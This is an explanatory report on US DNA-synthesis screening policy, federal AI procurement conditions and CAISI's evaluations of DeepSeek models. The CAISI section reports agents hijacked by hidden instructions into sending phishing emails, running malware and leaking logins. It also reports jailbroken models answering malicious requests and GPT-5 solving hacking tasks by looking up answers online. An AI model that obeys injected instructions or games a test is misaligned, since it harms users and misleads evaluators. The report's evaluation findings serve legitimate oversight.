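An order arrives as a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA and RNA. Software compares the string with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order. Many matches are false alarms, because dangerous organisms share much of their code with harmless relatives.

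The supplier also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus, so the sequence alone often can't show whether an order is legitimate. The supplier then asks for more information, fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

### The American rule, from one order to the next

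Section 4.4(b) of Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require recipients, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework. Most of the order's other provisions on biology concerned AI models, but this one applied to purchases whether or not the buyer had used AI.

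The result was OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released on 29 April 2024 and revised that September. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes its two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, and check that customers with flagged orders were legitimate. From 13 October 2026, the minimum length would fall to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would also screen for sequences known to make an organism more harmful, even those from unregulated organisms.

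Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics, for example, "self-attests" on its web page *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* that it complies with the framework. A university buyer could rely on such a statement but had little means of checking it.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage had been due to start. The order is mainly about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but section 4(b) gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also required OSTP to replace a separate policy on dangerous research, which was due to start on 6 May and which institutions had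 already prepared for.

Laboratories' obligations in the meantime were unclear. Epstein and colleagues write that the new order "countermanded" the funding condition, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the 2024 framework as in place until OSTP revised it.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan restated the condition, calling for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. It also called for the government to enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation, and proposed that suppliers share data to help identify malicious customers. The plan set no date, and the executive order's deadline passed in early August without a new framework. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP to ask whether one existed. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400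 days had passed since the order.

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. By then even the second-stage date of the old framework had passed. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes and comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from CITI Program, a training provider for research institutions, also covers them.

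| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply to keep funding | Federally funded life-sciences researchers | The same, including subrecipients of grants |
| Shortest order screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who checks the screening | Mainly the supplier itself | NIST verifies the screening services |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on sale; built-in screening recommended from October 2026 | A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |
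| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners and suppliers both report them |

A supplier that meets the terms goes on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", which the health department will maintain jointly with the agriculture department. The supplier must send each order of 50 nucleotides or more to a verified screener, verify its customers and keep its records for at least eight years.

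As of December 2026, the new policy has replaced the 2024 framework, but its requirements are still being phased in, and funded laboratories do not yet have a complete official list to buy DNA from. The schedule runs for 340 days, so the policy takes full effect around 11 October 2027.

### Why suppliers screen when the duty falls on buyers

The government has told recipients of its research funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. It has not ordered any supplier to screen, and relies on suppliers wanting to keep these customers. This approach let two administrations act without a new law, because agencies can attach conditions to grants, whereas regulating a whole industry generally requires authority from Congress.

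The pressure on a supplier to screen depends on how many of its customers receive federal funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of the American customer base for synthetic DNA, although no official figure exists. A general supplier that refused to screen could therefore lose most of its American customers, while one that sold only to private companies would lose none.

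The 2026 policy increases the pressure on buyers. It ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so an institution that wrongly certifies its compliance could face a fraud case as well as losing a grant. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. NTI adds that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchases centrally, since one careless order could threaten the funding of hundreds of uninvolved people.

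Bad test results cost AI developers nothing under Biden's order, but a DNA supplier that fails NIST's verification will lose access to customers.

### Who the condition misses

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Executive Order 14292 was meant to extend screening to this research too, but the November policy is intended only to encourage it. Some private buyers will be screened anyway, because suppliers may find it simpler to treat every order alike, but nothing requires suppliers to do so.

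The policy applies to foreign suppliers only if they want to sell to American grant-holders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that access to the American market may persuade suppliers elsewhere to screen. That is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells mainly within its own country has much less reason to care about an American list.

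Benchtop machines are another gap. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the 2024 framework for setting no mandatory rules for manufacturers and customers outside federally funded research. The 2026 policy sets much stricter requirements for how machines work, but only for new ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is worried about the many machines already in laboratories, according to 王方's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. Gronvall also points out that synthesis is only one way to alter an organism's DNA, and would like more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

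These gaps matter most if the people most likely to misuse DNA are outside funded institutions. That seems a reasonable guess about a lone attacker. A grant-holder at a university already works under biosafety rules and among colleagues. The condition may still affect people it doesn't cover. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who considers some of the policy's key wording vague, hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers and so make dangerous sequences harder for a skilled individual to get.

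### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only Congress can require screening of private buyers' orders. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, was the first bill to propose mandatory standards. Two bipartisan bills are now pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law covering every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners. NTI's target for the law is early in the next Congress, which first meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

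The proposal has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter of June 2026 signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

The suppliers' support is partly commercial. Firms that screen bear costs that their less careful rivals avoid, as the November policy's preamble acknowledges. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would turn this disadvantage into an advantage, because firms unwilling to comply would lose access to the world's largest synthesis market. The same reasoning worries people who fear regulatory capture, in which established companies shape a rule to keep out competitors.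 Mehta and Hopkins count capture among the main policy challenges, along with gridlock in Congress and keeping the rules up to date. ARI responds that uniform standards prevent capture. Much would depend on whether small suppliers could use a verified screener cheaply or had to build their own systems.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. A January note from ARI (2026) reports that Britain is due to consider making screening mandatory and that the European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law. The European proposal would put duties on sellers whoever pays for the research, so it would avoid the main weakness of the American condition, but it will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it. New Zealand is also working on rules.

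### Testing the screening software

The November policy depends on NIST being able to tell good screeners from bad ones. In some respects this is easier than testing a language model. An evaluator can assemble a set of dangerous and harmless sequences, run the software on them, and count the dangerous sequences it misses and the harmless ones it flags. Software that compares sequences by fixed rules produces the same output every time, so another laboratory with the same test set, program version and database version should be able to reproduce the result.

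The sample still has to be large enough. For NIST to be 95% confident that a screener misses fewer than 1% of dangerous sequences, the screener would have to catch all of about 300 test sequences. A screener that missed exactly 1% would have a 0.99ⁿ probability of catching all of *n* independent sequences, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. NIST would need more sequences if many of them came from the same few organisms.

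Validity is harder to establish because suppliers and scientists do not fully agree on which sequences are dangerous, so two screeners could disagree about an order without either making a mistake. NIST will maintain an official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. This gives everyone a common standard, though it could still be wrong or out of date. In its advice on the new policy, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium strongly supported screening that others can verify (EBRC, 2025).

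AI makes the problem worse, because a protein-design tool can produce a protein that may do the same job as a known toxin with a different sequence. Microsoft researchers and their partners studied this in a 2025 paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used openly available design software to create altered versions of proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and found that the screening programs DNA suppliers use did not reliably detect the sequences. After the researchers worked with the makers of the screening programs on a fix, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work.

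The study showed that screening programs can be compared on a common set of hard cases, that the results can lead to a repair within months, and that a program can do well on known sequences but badly on new ones. The 97% figure applies to versions that software predicted would work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the detected or missed versions would have been harmful. The figure also reflects the design tools of that time. NTI wants the law to authorise NIST to test screening programs against AI-designed sequences. These tests would need new test sets regularly as the design tools improve.

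Even with good screening software, a supplier can ignore warnings or accept false identities, so NIST will red-team suppliers as well as screeners. Red-teaming a supplier tests people and procedures, so the results will probably vary more between testers than those of a software benchmark. NIST also has to decide how much to publish. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, recommends that disclosures leave would-be attackers uncertain about suppliers' defences. If NIST follows this advice, its results, like UK AISI's, may be hard for outsiders to check.

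The more immediate doubt is whether NIST will have the money. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes an existing programme in this field, but the policy makes the agency's new duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the funding. Any delay at NIST will also delay the official list of suppliers, because suppliers can't qualify without a verified screener.

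### What it means for suppliers, laboratories and AI developers

Much of suppliers' continuing cost is likely to be staff time spent on false alarms. A company with 100,000 orders a year whose software wrongly flags 1% of them would have 1,000 false alarms. If each takes an hour to resolve, the work would fill roughly half of one employee's working year. At 5%, the company would need two or three people. Lowering the minimum length from 200 nucleotides to 50 means screening more orders and probably raises the rate of false alarms, because harmless organisms have more short sequences than long ones in common with dangerous organisms. NIST's standards will need to limit false alarms as well as misses, because a screener could otherwise meet the standards by flagging every order.

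Makers of benchtop machines face a bigger change, because they have to redesign the product. The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* is a guide to the 2024 framework for suppliers, manufacturers and customers. The Center explains elsewhere that, under this framework, manufacturers "should" build in screening from October 2026. Now manufacturers that want to sell a new machine to grant-holders must ensure that it does not print unauthorised sequences.

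Funded laboratories will have to find out which of their suppliers are on the list, switch if necessary and keep evidence of compliance. Esvelt expects a heavy workload for institutions' biosafety officers. Some institutions have already done similar work. Rutgers University, for example, published *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* to communicate the earlier requirement, and then had to explain that a new executive order required OSTP to rewrite that requirement.

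The policy does not require makers of biological AI tools to test their software, restrict who uses it or disclose what it can design. It may affect them indirectly, when a supplier queries a customer's order for a protein that their tool designed. A funded laboratory that both develops such tools and makes the proteins must still follow the purchasing rule. Other policies deal more directly with the tools, including a July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research reported in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, also treats the governance of these tools and the screening of orders as separate tasks.

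The condition barely affects developers of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It applies to them only if they use federal life-sciences money to buy DNA, perhaps for a laboratory study of what their models can do. No biological evaluation result, however alarming, changes their obligations under the policy. This may help to explain why their chief executives could sign the June letter so readily, since mandatory screening would reduce the danger from their products while suppliers and laboratories did the work. That doesn't make the letter wrong, because screening protects against models whose developers ignore every voluntary agreement, including models whose weights anyone can download, and testing a cooperative company's model cannot do that.

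## 2024 to 2026: safety conditions in government purchasing

### How a purchase condition works

The DNA-screening rule applies to people who receive public research money. Governments can also set safety conditions for companies that want to sell to them. An agency that wants a chatbot for its staff publishes a solicitation listing what suppliers must provide, which can include test results, documents about how the developer trained the model, or access for officials to run their own tests. A company that refuses loses the sale, and one that agrees but later breaks the terms may lose the contract.

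A law usually covers more developers than an American purchasing rule, which does not bind a developer that sells only to private customers. The law firm Ropes & Gray contrasts America's voluntary approach to frontier models with the European Union's mandatory AI Act. The Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models they put on the European market, even if no public body ever buys one. However, an American president can set purchasing rules without waiting for Congress, and the next president can withdraw them just as quickly.

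Two bodies write most of the US purchasing rules for civilian agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to put in their contracts through numbered memos. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies buy from. Defence has its own rules. None of the main rules since 2024 requires frontier models to reach a pass mark on a named safety test.

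| Rule | What the supplier provides | Who tests | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-24-18 (September 2024) | Records of tests and red-teaming | Supplier, agency or outsiders | Agency stops risky uses |
| OMB memo M-25-22 (April 2025) | Access and time for tests | Agency, or supplier under supervision | Depends on the contract |
| OMB memo M-26-04 (December 2025) | Usage policy, model documentation, user guidance, feedback channel | Mainly the supplier | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct a breach |
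| Defence act for fiscal 2026 (December 2025) | Not yet settled | Defense Department | Not yet settled |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Contract terms that stop the supplier disabling or altering a system | National security agencies | Termination for repeated breaches, with temporary waivers |
| GSA clause (October 2026) | Access for automated tests, notice of weaker safeguards | Government | Suspension at any time |

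### The red-teaming records that agencies briefly had to demand

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), or M-24-18, had the strongest rules on red-teaming. An agency's contract for general-use generative AI had to require the supplier to document its testing before and after release, any red-teaming by its own staff or outsiders, and what it had done about the problems found. The records had to be detailed enough for the agency to reproduce the results "where appropriate, if practicable". The memo encouraged agencies to ask about nine kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information.

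Agencies could also count a report from the US AI Safety Institute towards compliance. This gave developers a commercial reason to accept the institute's voluntary tests, since one government evaluation could help them sell to many agencies.

The memo's rules for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, came closest to a technical standard. These systems had to enforce minimum quality criteria for the images they used, and Young suggested basing the criteria on an international standard. There was no comparable standard for testing a frontier model's dangerous abilities.

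The red-teaming rules covered solicitations issued from 23 March 2025. OMB replaced the memo eleven days later, on 3 April, so only a few suppliers can have had to meet them.

### The replacements of April 2025

OMB issued two memos that day. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, agencies must manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, in which a system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. According to the National Law Review, agencies must pause or stop high-impact uses that don't meet the minimum requirements, and must publicly report and justify any waivers. The agency is responsible for complying, but a supplier may lose the business if its product doesn't meet the requirements.

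M-25-22, published as *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), governs purchases. Agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable", and their contracts must let them monitor performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, agencies must choose the test data themselves. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use and be hidden from the supplier. An agency may let the supplier run a test instead, but must supervise closely and require enough detail to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable.

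Testing on hidden, realistic data is good practice, but each agency will use different questions, so scores can't be compared across agencies. The tests also measure whether a product suits the agency's task, not whether the model is dangerous. A model could summarise benefit claims accurately and still help a novice grow a virus. M-25-22 has no separate section on generative AI, so it drops both the requirement for red-teaming records and the suggested questions about weapons.

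### Ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for language models that agencies buy. A model must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

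OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies how to apply these principles. Every solicitation for a language model must ask for at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Large developers already publish most of these.

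An agency that wants more information can ask for the supplier's own bias tests and the methods used. One method compares the answers to paired prompts, such as the same question asked about politicians from opposing parties. The memo doesn't specify which pairs to use, how to score the answers or how large a difference is acceptable, so an agency can't use the results to rank suppliers. China's test of political content does set a sample size and a pass mark, though companies there also write their own questions.

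Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must add the terms to an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending it. If a supplier refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memo advises agencies to support this by stating in the contract that the requirements are material to payment. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

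### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The OMB memos exempt national security systems. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to set up a team on AI models and produce a standard framework for assessing them. The framework is not due until June 2027, so suppliers don't yet know which tests their models will have to pass.

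The most important use of military buying power so far has been to oppose a developer's own safety limits. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the administration then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a status that lets officials exclude a supplier from defence work.

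The government is reasonably concerned about depending on software that a company could restrict during a war, and about letting that company decide which lawful missions it will support. But it could have addressed these concerns by buying from another supplier. The designation went further and treated the company as a security risk, even though it had openly stated its limits.

In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked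 the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was about contract terms and control rather than an evaluation result, so a developer whose models had passed every safety test could have lost its government business in the same way.

### NSPM-11

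While the case was in the courts, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House memorandum NSPM-11, of 5 June 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even where those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it.

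The ban on unapproved changes helps with testing because the version in use should be the one that officials tested. But a developer that finds a dangerous flaw may have to wait for approval before fixing it.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

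The standard test methods that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 were due by 3 October 2026. They may remain classified, so a supplier without security clearance could be tested by a method it can't read.

### GSA's right to run its own tests

GSA published the first draft of its contract terms on 6 March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allowed the government to use its own benchmarks to test a supplier's system at any time, and required the supplier to provide the tools to run them automatically. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose, and officials did not have to disclose the questions or methods. The draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", and allowed only American AI.

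Suppliers objected, and GSA issued a softer version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the changes. The new version limited the government's use of a model to the purposes of the contract, whereas the March draft had allowed "any lawful Government purpose". It required the government to give written notice, explain its reasons and allow time for a remedy before terminating a contract for breach of the neutrality principles. Contractors had to "maximize" their use of American AI, but no longer had to use it exclusively.

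The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government kept its right to run automated tests and can now suspend use of a model at any time. The June version allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

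Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers materially more biased or less truthful. This is the clause's most useful provision for safety, because an old test result is weak evidence about a model that has since changed. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that contractors also have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

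Automated tests on the working system are a good way to detect such changes, but officials need to allow for chance. For example, a fall from 80% to 74% between two different sets of 200 questions would be within the margin of error. A supplier facing suspension over such a result would need to know the method to challenge it.

The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's normal regulations, and the agency has not set dates for making it permanent. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some critics of the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work. The clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks by early December, and there are no public results from tests under it. Nobody outside government can yet say which benchmarks officials use, or whether any supplier has lost a contract because of a poor score.

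### Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs consider American companies' growing use of these models a security risk. Companies like the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended building up American alternatives.

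The report's recommendation doesn't bind agencies. The GSA clause already has rules on foreign control, with an exception for models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek generally keep their training data private, so the exception wouldn't cover their models. But the clause doesn't normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. A ban that applied to all contract work could go further and cover, for example, a coding assistant that a contractor's programmers use.

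A ban based on a model's origin is easy to write and needs no evaluation, but it would exclude a safe Chinese model and admit an unsafe American one. Testing could find a measurable weakness, such as poor resistance to jailbreaks. The best argument for also considering origin is that testing might miss a hidden backdoor.

### What the conditions do to developers

There is no reliable public estimate of what these terms cost suppliers. In comments on GSA's June draft, the contractors' association PSC (2026) warned of disproportionate compliance burdens and asked for a phased introduction. Much of the cost of legal review and documentation is the same whatever the size of the sale. A fixed cost of $500,000, for example, would be 5% of a $10 million contract but 0.05% of a $1 billion one. Large developers also already have relevant staff and published model documents.

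That should favour large firms, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). One of their objections was that it might exclude open-source AI. A developer that gives its model away may not know that a contractor is using it, so it can't easily promise anything to the government. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026). In the final clause, GSA passed duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

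Government terms may also spread to private contracts. Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Guidance on Acquisition of AI in the Federal Government* predicted that M-24-18 would influence industry standards, but OMB withdrew the memo before the prediction could be tested. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, urges private buyers to copy the GSA clause's combination of notice of changes, early access to the replacement model and tests by the buyer. This is one writer's advice, and a private firm may lack the bargaining power to follow it. Nobody has yet published a count of private contracts with such terms.

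Some observers expect purchasing to make voluntary testing compulsory in practice. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to submit models for classified testing before release. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that companies with government contracts may have to take part as an "unofficial requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard. It cites California's certification scheme for the state's AI suppliers, introduced in 2026, as an example of how rules for one purpose can shape a wider market.

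This is plausible, because a developer hoping for a large defence contract has good reason to keep officials happy. But there is no public example of an agency rejecting a supplier for declining the tests. NSPM-11 doesn't list declining them as grounds for termination, and unlike M-24-18, M-25-22 and M-26-04 don't give suppliers credit for government safety tests. A solicitation that made the classified tests a condition of bidding would be clear evidence, though for the most sensitive contracts that document might be secret.

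## 2025 to 2026: the American centre turns to national security and Chinese models

Officials deciding whether a contractor may use a Chinese model can already consult some test results. Most come from CAISI, the American institute that the Trump administration renamed and gave new tasks before it published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025.

### New names and a new mission

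After becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025, UK AISI went on testing for self-replication as well as for hacking and weapons.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of ARI, as calling this a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson was right in many respects, since the centre stayed inside NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still led unclassified testing for national security.

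In an October 2024 memorandum, Biden asked the institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own. The new mission from NIST focuses instead on "demonstrable risks" and mentions covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. The centre, which tests American products, must now also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

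The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed CAISI to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and look for security weaknesses and foreign influence. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes the plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI could withhold the results, since the plan required it to publish them only "as appropriate".

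### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The American institute tested R1 within a week, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department.

CAISI published a fuller evaluation on 30 September. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built the others privately with universities and other agencies.

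The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI later published eight of the scores beside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
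|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 82.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
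| SMT 2025 (maths) | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

The conclusion depends on which American model V3.1 is compared with. It trailed GPT-5 on every test, but it beat Opus 4 on both maths tests and gpt-oss on everything except hacking. GPT-5's lead on Cybench also needs a small correction, because CAISI searched the transcripts for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. Three cases among 40 tasks could account for at most 7.5 points of a gap of more than 33.

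CAISI tested in a simulated environment whether hidden instructions could hijack AI agents, diverting them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents obeyed, since rates of 60% and 5% would give the same ratio as 12% and 1%.

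When CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American reference models to 8%. This is the clearest result in the evaluation, because the gap is larger than any plausible margin of error.

CAISI asked DeepSeek's models and American models politically sensitive questions (190, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*) and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did.

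### How to repeat the cost comparison

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, which surprised people who knew DeepSeek as the cheap option. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

CAISI described its method in May 2026, when it compared a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.4 mini. Anyone with access to both models can follow it:

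1. Choose the American model. CAISI ruled out those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.
2. Give both models the same tasks, with the same agent software and token budget.
3. Keep only the tasks that both models solve.
4. For each of these tasks, count the new input tokens, the cached input tokens (text the server has already processed) and the output tokens. Multiply each count by the developer's price and add the three results.
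5. Average the costs for each model and divide DeepSeek's average by the other. A result above 1 means DeepSeek costs more.

Whether V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini depended on how many tokens each needed, as well as on their prices. Per million tokens, V4 Pro cost $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. If a task took each model 100,000 new input tokens, 400,000 cached ones and 20,000 output tokens, V4 Pro would cost about 25 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 19.5 cents, a ratio of 1.28. If V4 Pro needed only half as many tokens of each kind, it would cost about 12.5 cents and the ratio would fall to 0.64.

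This time DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison is limited because it excludes tasks that only one model can solve and uses the developers' prices, which don't apply to a company running downloaded weights on its own machines.

### Did CAISI repeat the same tests?

Only in part. Each report after the first covered fewer subjects, and the benchmarks changed as models mastered the old ones.

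| Model and date of report | Capability tests | Cost | Hijacking | Safeguards | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
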